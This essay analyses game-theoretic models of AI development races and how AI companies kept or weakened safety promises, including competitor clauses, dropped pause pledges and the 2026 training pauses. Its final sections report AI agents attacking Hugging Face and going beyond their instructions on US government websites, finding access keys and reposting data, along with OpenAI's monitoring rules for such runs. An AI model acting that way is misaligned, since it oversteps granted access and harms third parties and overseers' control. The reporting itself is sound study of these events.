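In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that goes fast earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also goes fast. Both developers therefore go fast and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful. An unenforced promise to be careful doesn't change this, because even a developer that fully believes its rival's promise does better by going fast.

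In the assurance game, each developer does best by matching its rival. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, being careful earns 4p on average and going fast earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is therefore better when p is above 2/3. A promise that raises a developer's estimate of p from one half to three quarters makes the developer switch from fast to careful, but a promise that raises it from one fifth to one half does not.

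### Which game describes AI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write the usual case for racing to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, then lower two of the payoffs. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain lasting domination, and the payoff for both sides racing from 2 to 1, because of the risks. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, the one that gives the highest payoff whatever the rival does.

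The revised payoffs barely support a promise, though. Racing and restraint now both earn 3 against a restrained rival, but racing still earns 1 instead of 0 against a racing rival, so a government with any doubt about its rival's restraint would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cooperation brings further benefits. If they are right, those benefits would break the tie in favour of restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with the stronger claim that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, because racing maximises threats such as great-power conflict and loss of control.

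Which game developers are in can depend on the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates payoffs for developers who are either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe developers earn 59 points each. An unsafe developer that avoids disaster earns 121.6 against a safe one and 68 against another unsafe one, while a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns only 5.4. If the risk of disaster is below about 51 per cent, an unsafe developer earns more on average whatever the other does. Between 51 and 92 per cent the developers are in an assurance game, and above 92 per cent a safe developer earns more whatever the other does.

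The lower threshold is high because an unsafe developer with a safe rival earns about twice what it would if both were safe. The upper threshold is high because a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns almost nothing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same pattern in a much more detailed model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm would change on its own). At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing" (staying close to what safety research can handle) are equilibria.

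A promise makes much difference only at intermediate risk, because at low risk the firms would break it and at high risk they would hold back without it. Faster safety research and more patience make pacing easier to sustain, but Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Their model has only two firms and no finish line, and the firms cannot speed up safety research themselves.

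A shared danger does not always make rivals careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AGI as a race to be first and finds that the shared risk of catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision. If a state would suffer equally from a catastrophe whether it or its rival caused it, the risk gives it no reason to prefer coming second, and only the fear of losing affects its choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses makes disaster less likely. The two models differ on whether one party's restraint makes everyone safer or merely lets a rival cause the same disaster a little later. Restraint might gain useful time when there is one close rival, but probably much less when there are ten.

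### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises are weak evidence even in an assurance game. A developer that secretly plans to go fast gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival goes fast, so it wants its rival to be careful. A developer will therefore promise to be careful whatever it plans to do, and a rival that knows this learns nothing from the promise.

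In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) distinguish two properties that make a promise believable. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. "I will be careful" has neither property in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game it is self-committing but not self-signalling, as Aumann argued. Farrell and Rabin accept his logic but suspect that talk would still help the players coordinate a good deal. In that game, a developer that expects its rival to believe the promise has good reason to keep it, and the rival can work that out.

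In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested the disagreement on 252 participants in Barcelona, mostly students, who played for small sums over ten rounds with changing partners. In most sessions one player in each pair could send a written message about what he or she intended to do. The table gives the share of pairs in which both players made the cooperative choice, the equivalent of "careful".

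| Game and order of events | Both cooperated |
|---|---|
| Assurance game, no message | 16% |
| Assurance game, message and then choice | 86% |
| Assurance game, choice and then message | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message and then choice | 2% |

In one of the assurance games, which had the same threshold of 2/3 as the game above, a message raised joint cooperation from 21 to 84 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time but kept the promise only about one time in ten. Farrell and Rabin had noted that people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often behave as if they were in a coordination game, because they like to return cooperation, but Charness's students showed very little of this tendency.

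When senders chose their action before writing the message, and receivers knew it, joint cooperation fell by more than half. Farrell had predicted this in 1988, reasoning that Aumann's criticism is strongest when the speaker has already decided. A company that signs a pledge after fixing its release date and ordering its chips is in the same position as those senders, so its pledge deserves less trust than one it makes before planning the model.

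The experiment probably overstates how well a declaration between rivals would work. Only one player sent messages in Charness's experiment, whereas the parties to a declaration usually promise together. Charness cites another experiment on a similar game, in which the share of cooperative choices rose only from 19 to 42 per cent when both players sent messages. The students could also read the payoffs on a sheet of paper, while developers and governments have to guess whether they are in an assurance game.

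### How a small doubt can start an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) studies governments that do not know each other's payoffs. Almost all would prefer that nobody armed, but a few would arm whatever their rival did, and those few can be enough to make everyone arm.

In an example with numbers chosen to fit their model, the cost of arming varies evenly from 0 to 1 among governments, the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival is 1.2, and the gain from being the only one armed is 0.02. The 2 per cent of governments with costs below 0.02 will arm regardless of what others do. Other governments know this, so those with slightly higher costs arm as a precaution, which brings the share to 4.4 per cent. That makes arming worthwhile for a few more, and the share rises to 7.1 and then 10.4 per cent. After fourteen such steps of reasoning, which each government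 can work through without waiting for a rival to act, every government arms.

Talk can prevent an arms race in a model by Baliga and Sjöström. The model has three types of government: very tough ones that always arm, fairly tough ones that want to do whatever their rival does, and normal ones that arm only if they are almost sure the rival will. In the equilibrium they construct, very tough and normal governments send a friendly message, and fairly tough ones send a hostile one. If both messages are friendly, normal governments do not arm. If both are hostile, neither side arms, because each knows that the other is willing to match restraint. If one is friendly and the other hostile, both arm. When very tough governments are rare enough, talk lowers the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

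In this equilibrium, the most aggressive governments also send the friendly message, so it doesn't prove good intentions. It is informative only because some governments refuse to send it. If every government sent it, nobody would learn anything and the arms race would go ahead. By this reasoning, a declaration against an AI race that every country signs is weaker evidence than one that some countries openly reject.

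Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the insincere friendly message with the naval agreement of 1935, which limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's and which Hitler did not intend to respect. They also point out that an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages always exists, and that talk is useless if the parties are in a prisoner's dilemma. The governments in their model decide only once, so none of them can build a reputation for keeping its word.

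### Repetition and slow detection

A promise can hold even in the prisoner's dilemma if the game is repeated. Suppose the two developers play it over many rounds, and each threatens to go fast permanently once it catches the other cheating. Let d be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one, and n the number of rounds before its rival notices its cheating.

A developer that stays careful gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. One that cheats gets 4 for n rounds and 1 in every round after that, worth (4 − 3dⁿ)/(1 − d). Staying careful is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3dⁿ, which means dⁿ must be at least 1/3.

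| Rounds before the rival notices (n) | Smallest d at which the promise holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

If the rival notices cheating after one round, the promise holds even between developers who care about the next round only a third as much as this one. If a round is a month and the rival takes a year to notice, both developers need to be very patient for the promise to hold. Slow detection makes cheating more attractive because the cheat keeps the advantage for longer and is punished later.

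Fudenberg and Koh reach the same conclusion about AI developers. In one version of their model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A longer delay lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes pacing harder to sustain. This concern is realistic because a company can use a strong AI model internally for months before releasing it. Finding a way for outsiders to see such a model sooner is a practical problem of verification, meaning checks by others that a party is keeping its promise.

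Repetition doesn't fully answer Aumann's objection. Farrell and Rabin discuss two companies that agree to restrict output under the threat of a price war, and note that each company, even if it planned to cheat, would like the other to believe in the agreement. Repetition in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The developers have a reason to keep the promise if they trust each other, but they still need grounds for that trust.

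#### Why a decisive finish breaks the promise

The threat of punishment works only while there are rounds left to punish in. If both developers know which round is the last, neither can be punished for cheating in it, so both will go fast. Neither then has a reason to hold back in the round before, because both will go fast in the last round anyway. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both will go fast from the start.

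An uncertain end does less damage to the promise than a known one. The weight d includes the chance that there will be a next round, so if the contest has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, an otherwise perfectly patient developer has a d of 0.9. The promise then survives even if cheating goes unnoticed for ten rounds. If the chance of ending is 30 per cent, the promise survives only if the rival notices within three rounds.

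An unenforced promise would be even harder to sustain in a race to AGI if the winner gained lasting dominance. Cheating would then bring a much larger reward than the extra point in the game above, and it could also end the race sooner. A developer that expects to reach AGI in six months has no punishment to fear if its rival would need eight months to notice the cheating. Repetition therefore helps most in contests without an end, such as ordinary competition for customers, and least in a race to AGI, which is the race that worries people most. The promise has a much better chance if the parties believe AI will keep improving for decades without a decisive winner.

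The repeated game leaves out honest mistakes. A developer might mistake a rival's harmless experiment for cheating and speed up permanently. Punishment also harms the developer that carries it out, which has to join the dangerous race it wanted to prevent.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Several teams compete once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

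A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters more and skimping on safety matters less.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that value is above 1, teams choose full safety.

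Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

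More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning safely and so less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins, is high. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. To lower it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. The Beijing principles' call for harmony would also have to work by lowering enmity. Signing a declaration does little to reduce enmity unless it changes how bad a rival's victory would actually be.

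In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of capabilities tends to raise the risk, because a team that learns that a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety. Faster detection helps in the repeated game because players can punish a rival that cuts safety. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety once and cannot punish anyone, so they can use what they learn only to decide how much risk to take. The model also leaves out promises, luck in research, and any harm from the losing teams' projects.

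### When more information helps

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, so the better-performing state no longer always wins. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead helps. A lead of 0.1, which a state could also gain by giving up a tenth of full safety, gives it a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 65 per cent chance when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original, in which the better performer always wins.

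Publishing everyone's capabilities reduces competition between states that discover they are far apart, but it leads states that discover they are close to cut safety to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m, which measures decisiveness, is below about 6. Since nobody knows how decisive a race to AGI would be, neither paper supports a general rule for or against openness about capabilities.

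Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States learned that this was wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers also cite Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as an example of openness making things worse. Its public launch made the Americans speed up a programme that President Eisenhower had not treated as urgent. These cases show that both effects can happen, but they can't test the model because they were chosen to illustrate it.

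The gap between rivals also affects what bargain they can make. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact that could sometimes enforce itself, in which the country behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side then has something to lose by cheating. A race clause that offers nothing in exchange for restraint lacks this advantage.

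### One developer's restraint and a common limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research into more capable AI. Each company gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the main example, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 69 months under a common limit on capability research, chosen to serve their joint interest.

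If one company adopts the common limit alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than if all three had adopted it. At full racing speed, the companies use 5 per cent of their computing power for safety and face a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Forcing every company to use 25 per cent for safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk to about 54 per cent, while the common limit on speed lowers it to about 4 per cent. By this estimate, a promise against corner-cutting, like Asilomar principle 5, would reduce the risk far less than a promise to slow down together.

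Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, and finds that the accord would not slow the race. Openness could slow it if every company published its discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead and all would slow to a common pace. But companies publish late and keep some research private.

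The numbers depend heavily on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. The model therefore cannot show that real companies race this hard. Each company in the model also picks its research share once and keeps it, so none can reward a rival's restraint or punish its cheating. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves little, but the model does not test whether rivals would follow if they could see that restraint.

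## What AI developers did after making promises

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its promise, so outsiders have to rely on comparisons to judge whether the promise changed its behaviour. The most useful evidence is what the company did when keeping the promise would put it at a disadvantage, for example when a rival was about to launch and a safety test needed another month. It also helps to compare the company with its own earlier behaviour and with companies that promised nothing.

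By this standard, publishing a safety policy is weak evidence. Writing one takes some staff time but doesn't lose the company any customers. The policy may only describe what the company already does, and the company can rewrite it later. It is still useful, because critics can hold the company to it.

AI companies that have made no promises are hard to find. Even DeepSeek, which joined neither of the main Western sets of commitments, signed safety commitments with sixteen other Chinese companies in December 2024. Companies also have other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and nervous customers, so their caution after making a promise may have little to do with it.

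### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 contains probably the most demanding race clause that any AI company has published. OpenAI wrote that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

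This clause settles three of the five questions that the Beijing clause leaves open. It binds OpenAI, requires it to stop competing with a rival and start helping it, and gives a rough threshold for when this applies. But nobody outside the company checks whether a rival has reached the threshold, and OpenAI faces no consequences if it ignores the clause. OpenAI also decides whether a rival is "value-aligned", and it has an interest in deciding that none is.

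The promise was consistent with how OpenAI's leaders talked at the time. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argues for keeping OpenAI under nonprofit control, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". A company that meant this could let a careful rival finish first without giving up anything it cared about.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival qualified under the clause. This doesn't prove that it broke its promise, because the clause applies only when another developer is ahead, and the leading companies constantly overtake one another. OpenAI came closest to merging with a rival in November 2023, when, according to The Information, its board approached Anthropic about combining the two companies after dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. Anthropic declined, and Altman was back within days. The board was looking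 for a way out of a crisis, so the episode is little evidence of how OpenAI applies the Charter.

The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 don't include the Charter's promise to stop competing. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments, international bodies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could apply in more situations than the Charter clause, since it doesn't require a rival to be close to AGI. But Altman only predicts this cooperation. He doesn't specify what would trigger it or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

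Altman also promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he doesn't repeat the 2018 promise or explain why it is missing. OpenAI could reply that the Charter still stands, so there was nothing to explain, but a rival would still be unwise to count on its help.

#### A fifth of the computing power

A smaller OpenAI promise is easier to judge because it included a number. In July 2023 the company said it would devote, over the next four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do the work.

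Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reports complaints that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety. Fortune reported the same month, from unnamed sources, that the team had never received its 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Altman and Brockman's reply was vague, at least as Neowin describes it. They said that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI and that they took their role very seriously.

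It seems fair to call this promise broken in substance, although OpenAI had three years left to spend the promised share and other teams continued to work on safety. From the first day, keeping the promise meant using chips for safety research that OpenAI could otherwise have used for products or new models. The team that depended on the promise lasted less than a year.

### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

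When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, some people in AI safety accused it of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier, meaning the best performance any AI model had reached. Several said they had heard this promise from the company's leaders in private, but Anthropic had never published it as a rule.

The closest public statement is in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023. The company wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, chosen not to release it then, and begun releasing it only once the gap to other public models had narrowed.

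Holding back Claude in 2022 was a sacrifice, at least in hindsight, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained a lead with consumers that Anthropic might have had. But Anthropic had few staff and no consumer product, so it may have had other reasons to wait.

Anthropic later said it believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art, and that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond it. Its defenders could add that aiming to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities is different from promising to stay behind. Its critics could answer that Anthropic's private assurances helped it recruit staff and raise money from people who worried about racing.

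Anthropic's leaders most likely described an intention that their listeners took as a commitment. The company did show restraint in 2022, but had stopped by 2024, when it had strong competitors and large computing bills. A private assurance is an especially poor way to restrain a race, because rivals can't respond to a promise they haven't heard and the company can deny making it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

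In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

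None of the commitments dealt specifically with racing, but several covered work that a company in a hurry might skip. As worded, the text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that only caught up with the leader had no obligations, even though followers may be the most tempted to cut corners.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. They looked for public evidence that each company had met each item. The average score was just over 50 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, far above the lowest-scoring company.

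The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the other five averaged a little over 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reason to keep security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Their main recommendation was that companies publish proof of compliance that others can verify.

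The study is the most systematic test of a promise by AI developers, but it measures disclosure at only one point in time. It has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, may have scored well because it already published long reports on its models.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments allow a better comparison of companies' behaviour before and after a promise. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe what level of risk would be intolerable and how the company would stay below it. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

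*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published such a framework, all of them among the twenty signatories. The signatories not on METR's list included IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu AI.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their policies before the summit, Google DeepMind by only a few days. The other nine published theirs afterwards, several within days of the deadline. This timing suggests that the promise probably led at least some of them to write a policy. No one has shown as clear an effect for the White House commitments.

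The deadline had less influence on what the policies contained. xAI, Elon Musk's company, published only a draft in February 2025. It said it would finish the policy within three months, but took six. In July, it released Grok 4, which it called the world's most intelligent model, without the usual safety report. It published a report in August. xAI had signed a promise to assess such models, but it launched Grok 4 before it had a final framework for doing so.

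By the end of 2025, no signatory had announced that it had used the extreme clause and given up a model because it could not make the risk tolerable. The training pauses of 2026 come closer, but the companies that paused all meant to continue.

### Shorter tests and hurried launches

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-documented case of a company rushing safety tests it had promised to run. The Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024) reported that the company had squeezed the tests into a single week to meet its launch date. Staff said OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one said. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

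Competition was probably part of the reason, since OpenAI announced GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. But a company can choose a launch date for publicity even if no rival is close in ability, so the timing doesn't prove it.

Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that testers who had been given months to examine GPT-4 had only days for newer models. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. One GPT-4 tester recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

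OpenAI's reply has some merit, since a computer can run in a night what once took people weeks, and a shorter test is not always a worse one. But automation mostly speeds up tests that people have already designed. It helps less with finding dangers nobody has thought of, and the tester's example suggests that finding those takes time. The reports also rely largely on unnamed sources, some of whom may have had grievances.

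Google DeepMind made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025 and published a safety report on the model weeks later. Google described the release as experimental and said it had tested the model. In August, sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Their complaint was reasonable if the commitment to report on new models covers a model that is labelled experimental but that millions of people can already use.

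In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download. Altman said it needed more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model* notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its own downloadable model, Kimi K2, on the same day. OpenAI let its rival go first and released its model in August, less than four weeks later. OpenAI might have wanted time to match Kimi K2. The safety explanation is also plausible, because a developer can correct a chatbot on its own servers after launch but can't recall a downloaded file.

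OpenAI scored highest on public disclosure in the study by Wang and colleagues, but its conduct varied from launch to launch, so the score is a poor guide to how carefully it treated any particular model.

### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals down

A competitor clause in a company's safety policy lets the company relax a safeguard because a rival lacks one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all adopted some version of this clause. The usual argument for it is based on marginal risk, the danger a new model adds to what already exists. If a rival has released a model that helps people make biological weapons, strong safeguards on a second, equally capable model protect few people, since a terrorist can use the first.

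OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, when it revised the Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* and *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) both linked the revision to growing competitive pressure. Before adjusting its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must then announce any change, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

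Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set safeguards according to how dangerous a model was. It expressly ruled out judging that danger by comparison with other companies' models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Under the policy, the fact that a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In October 2024, a footnote in the revised policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

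In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind made more of its policy conditional on what other developers do. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

| Company and date | What a rival must do | What the company may do | Conditions |
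|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Nothing a rival does counts | Nothing | None |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the risk, press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Not adopt some safeguards itself | None stated in the clause |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm the facts, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival |

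A competitor clause can be more honest than an unconditional promise. If a company will drop an expensive safeguard when its rivals do without it, outsiders are better off knowing that. Developers in the assurance game behave similarly, since each is careful only as long as its rival is.

Each clause sets out the conditions under which a company would follow a careless rival in lowering its safeguards, but none commits the company to raising them when a rival becomes more careful. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival helps less than it seems to. If the least careful company does 20 per cent of what is needed, a company that does 30 per cent has kept its word, and a third company can cite both to justify lowering its own safeguards.

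The clauses also depend on facts that outsiders rarely have. A company can see that a rival has released a model, but it may not know which safeguards the rival uses internally or how well they work. If it is under pressure to launch, it will be inclined to assume the worst. OpenAI's most useful condition is therefore its duty to announce a change, because critics could then dispute the evidence. OpenAI does not appear to have announced one so far.

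### What Anthropic did to its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy contained the strictest promise a leading developer had made about its own speed. The company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, regardless of what other companies did.

The promises had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone with basic technical knowledge make biological or chemical weapons. It therefore released the model under the stricter safeguards its policy required in that case, including automatic filters that block dangerous conversations. The filters use computing power and sometimes annoy honest users, drawbacks that several of Anthropic's competitors did not take on.

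But about a week before that release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated employees who might steal the model. The company argued that the risk was low. Changing a requirement just before it takes effect still looks bad, and a company can do this only with rules it wrote for itself.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unconditional promise to pause. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead promised to publish more about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

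Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He added that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Another reason Anthropic gave was that the science of testing models was less clear than it had expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. It also thought no company could meet some of the highest security requirements alone, and said governments had not passed the rules it had hoped its example would encourage.

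The argument is similar to Gan's finding that one company's restraint reduces risk far less than a common limit. An impartial critic would also have predicted it in 2023. The promise to pause demanded little of Anthropic while its models were far from dangerous, and the company withdrew it as they came closer to being dangerous. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors, but since then the sacrifice it would probably have to make to keep the promise had grown.

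The new condition is also weak because it requires a delay only when a company both leads the field and sees a significant risk. The company can avoid a delay by concluding that it is level with its rivals, which will often be true because the lead changes hands about once a month.

### The training pauses of 2026

Anthropic delayed its training twice within ten months of dropping its promise to pause. OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice in three months. These are the most expensive acts of restraint by AI developers on record.

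| Announced | Company | What it held up | Reason it gave | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and other work | An attack by its agents on another company, and a model with dangerous hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for its largest run |
| Early September | Anthropic | Some advanced training | Concern about attacks by rogue agents | Temporary |
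| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Agents that went beyond their instructions | About four weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of alignment and security | At least six weeks |

#### OpenAI's first pause

The first pause came after OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then let each type of work resume after a separate check.

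On 7 August OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the models it intended to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading company slowing a model because of concerns about hacking.

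The Preparedness Framework probably had some influence, because it gave OpenAI a named threshold that was hard to ignore once its own tests suggested that a model had reached it. The attack on Hugging Face probably mattered more. OpenAI acknowledged that before the incident it had not monitored all the training runs in which models used tools, concentrating on those it considered riskiest. It began monitoring all of them only after its agents had harmed another company.

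OpenAI estimates that the monitoring required by its new rules adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. No race clause in the declarations is nearly as detailed. But the rule is internal, and outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word that staff follow it.

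#### The pause of September

OpenAI stopped training again on Friday 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that it did so hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, they found keys that gave access to Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

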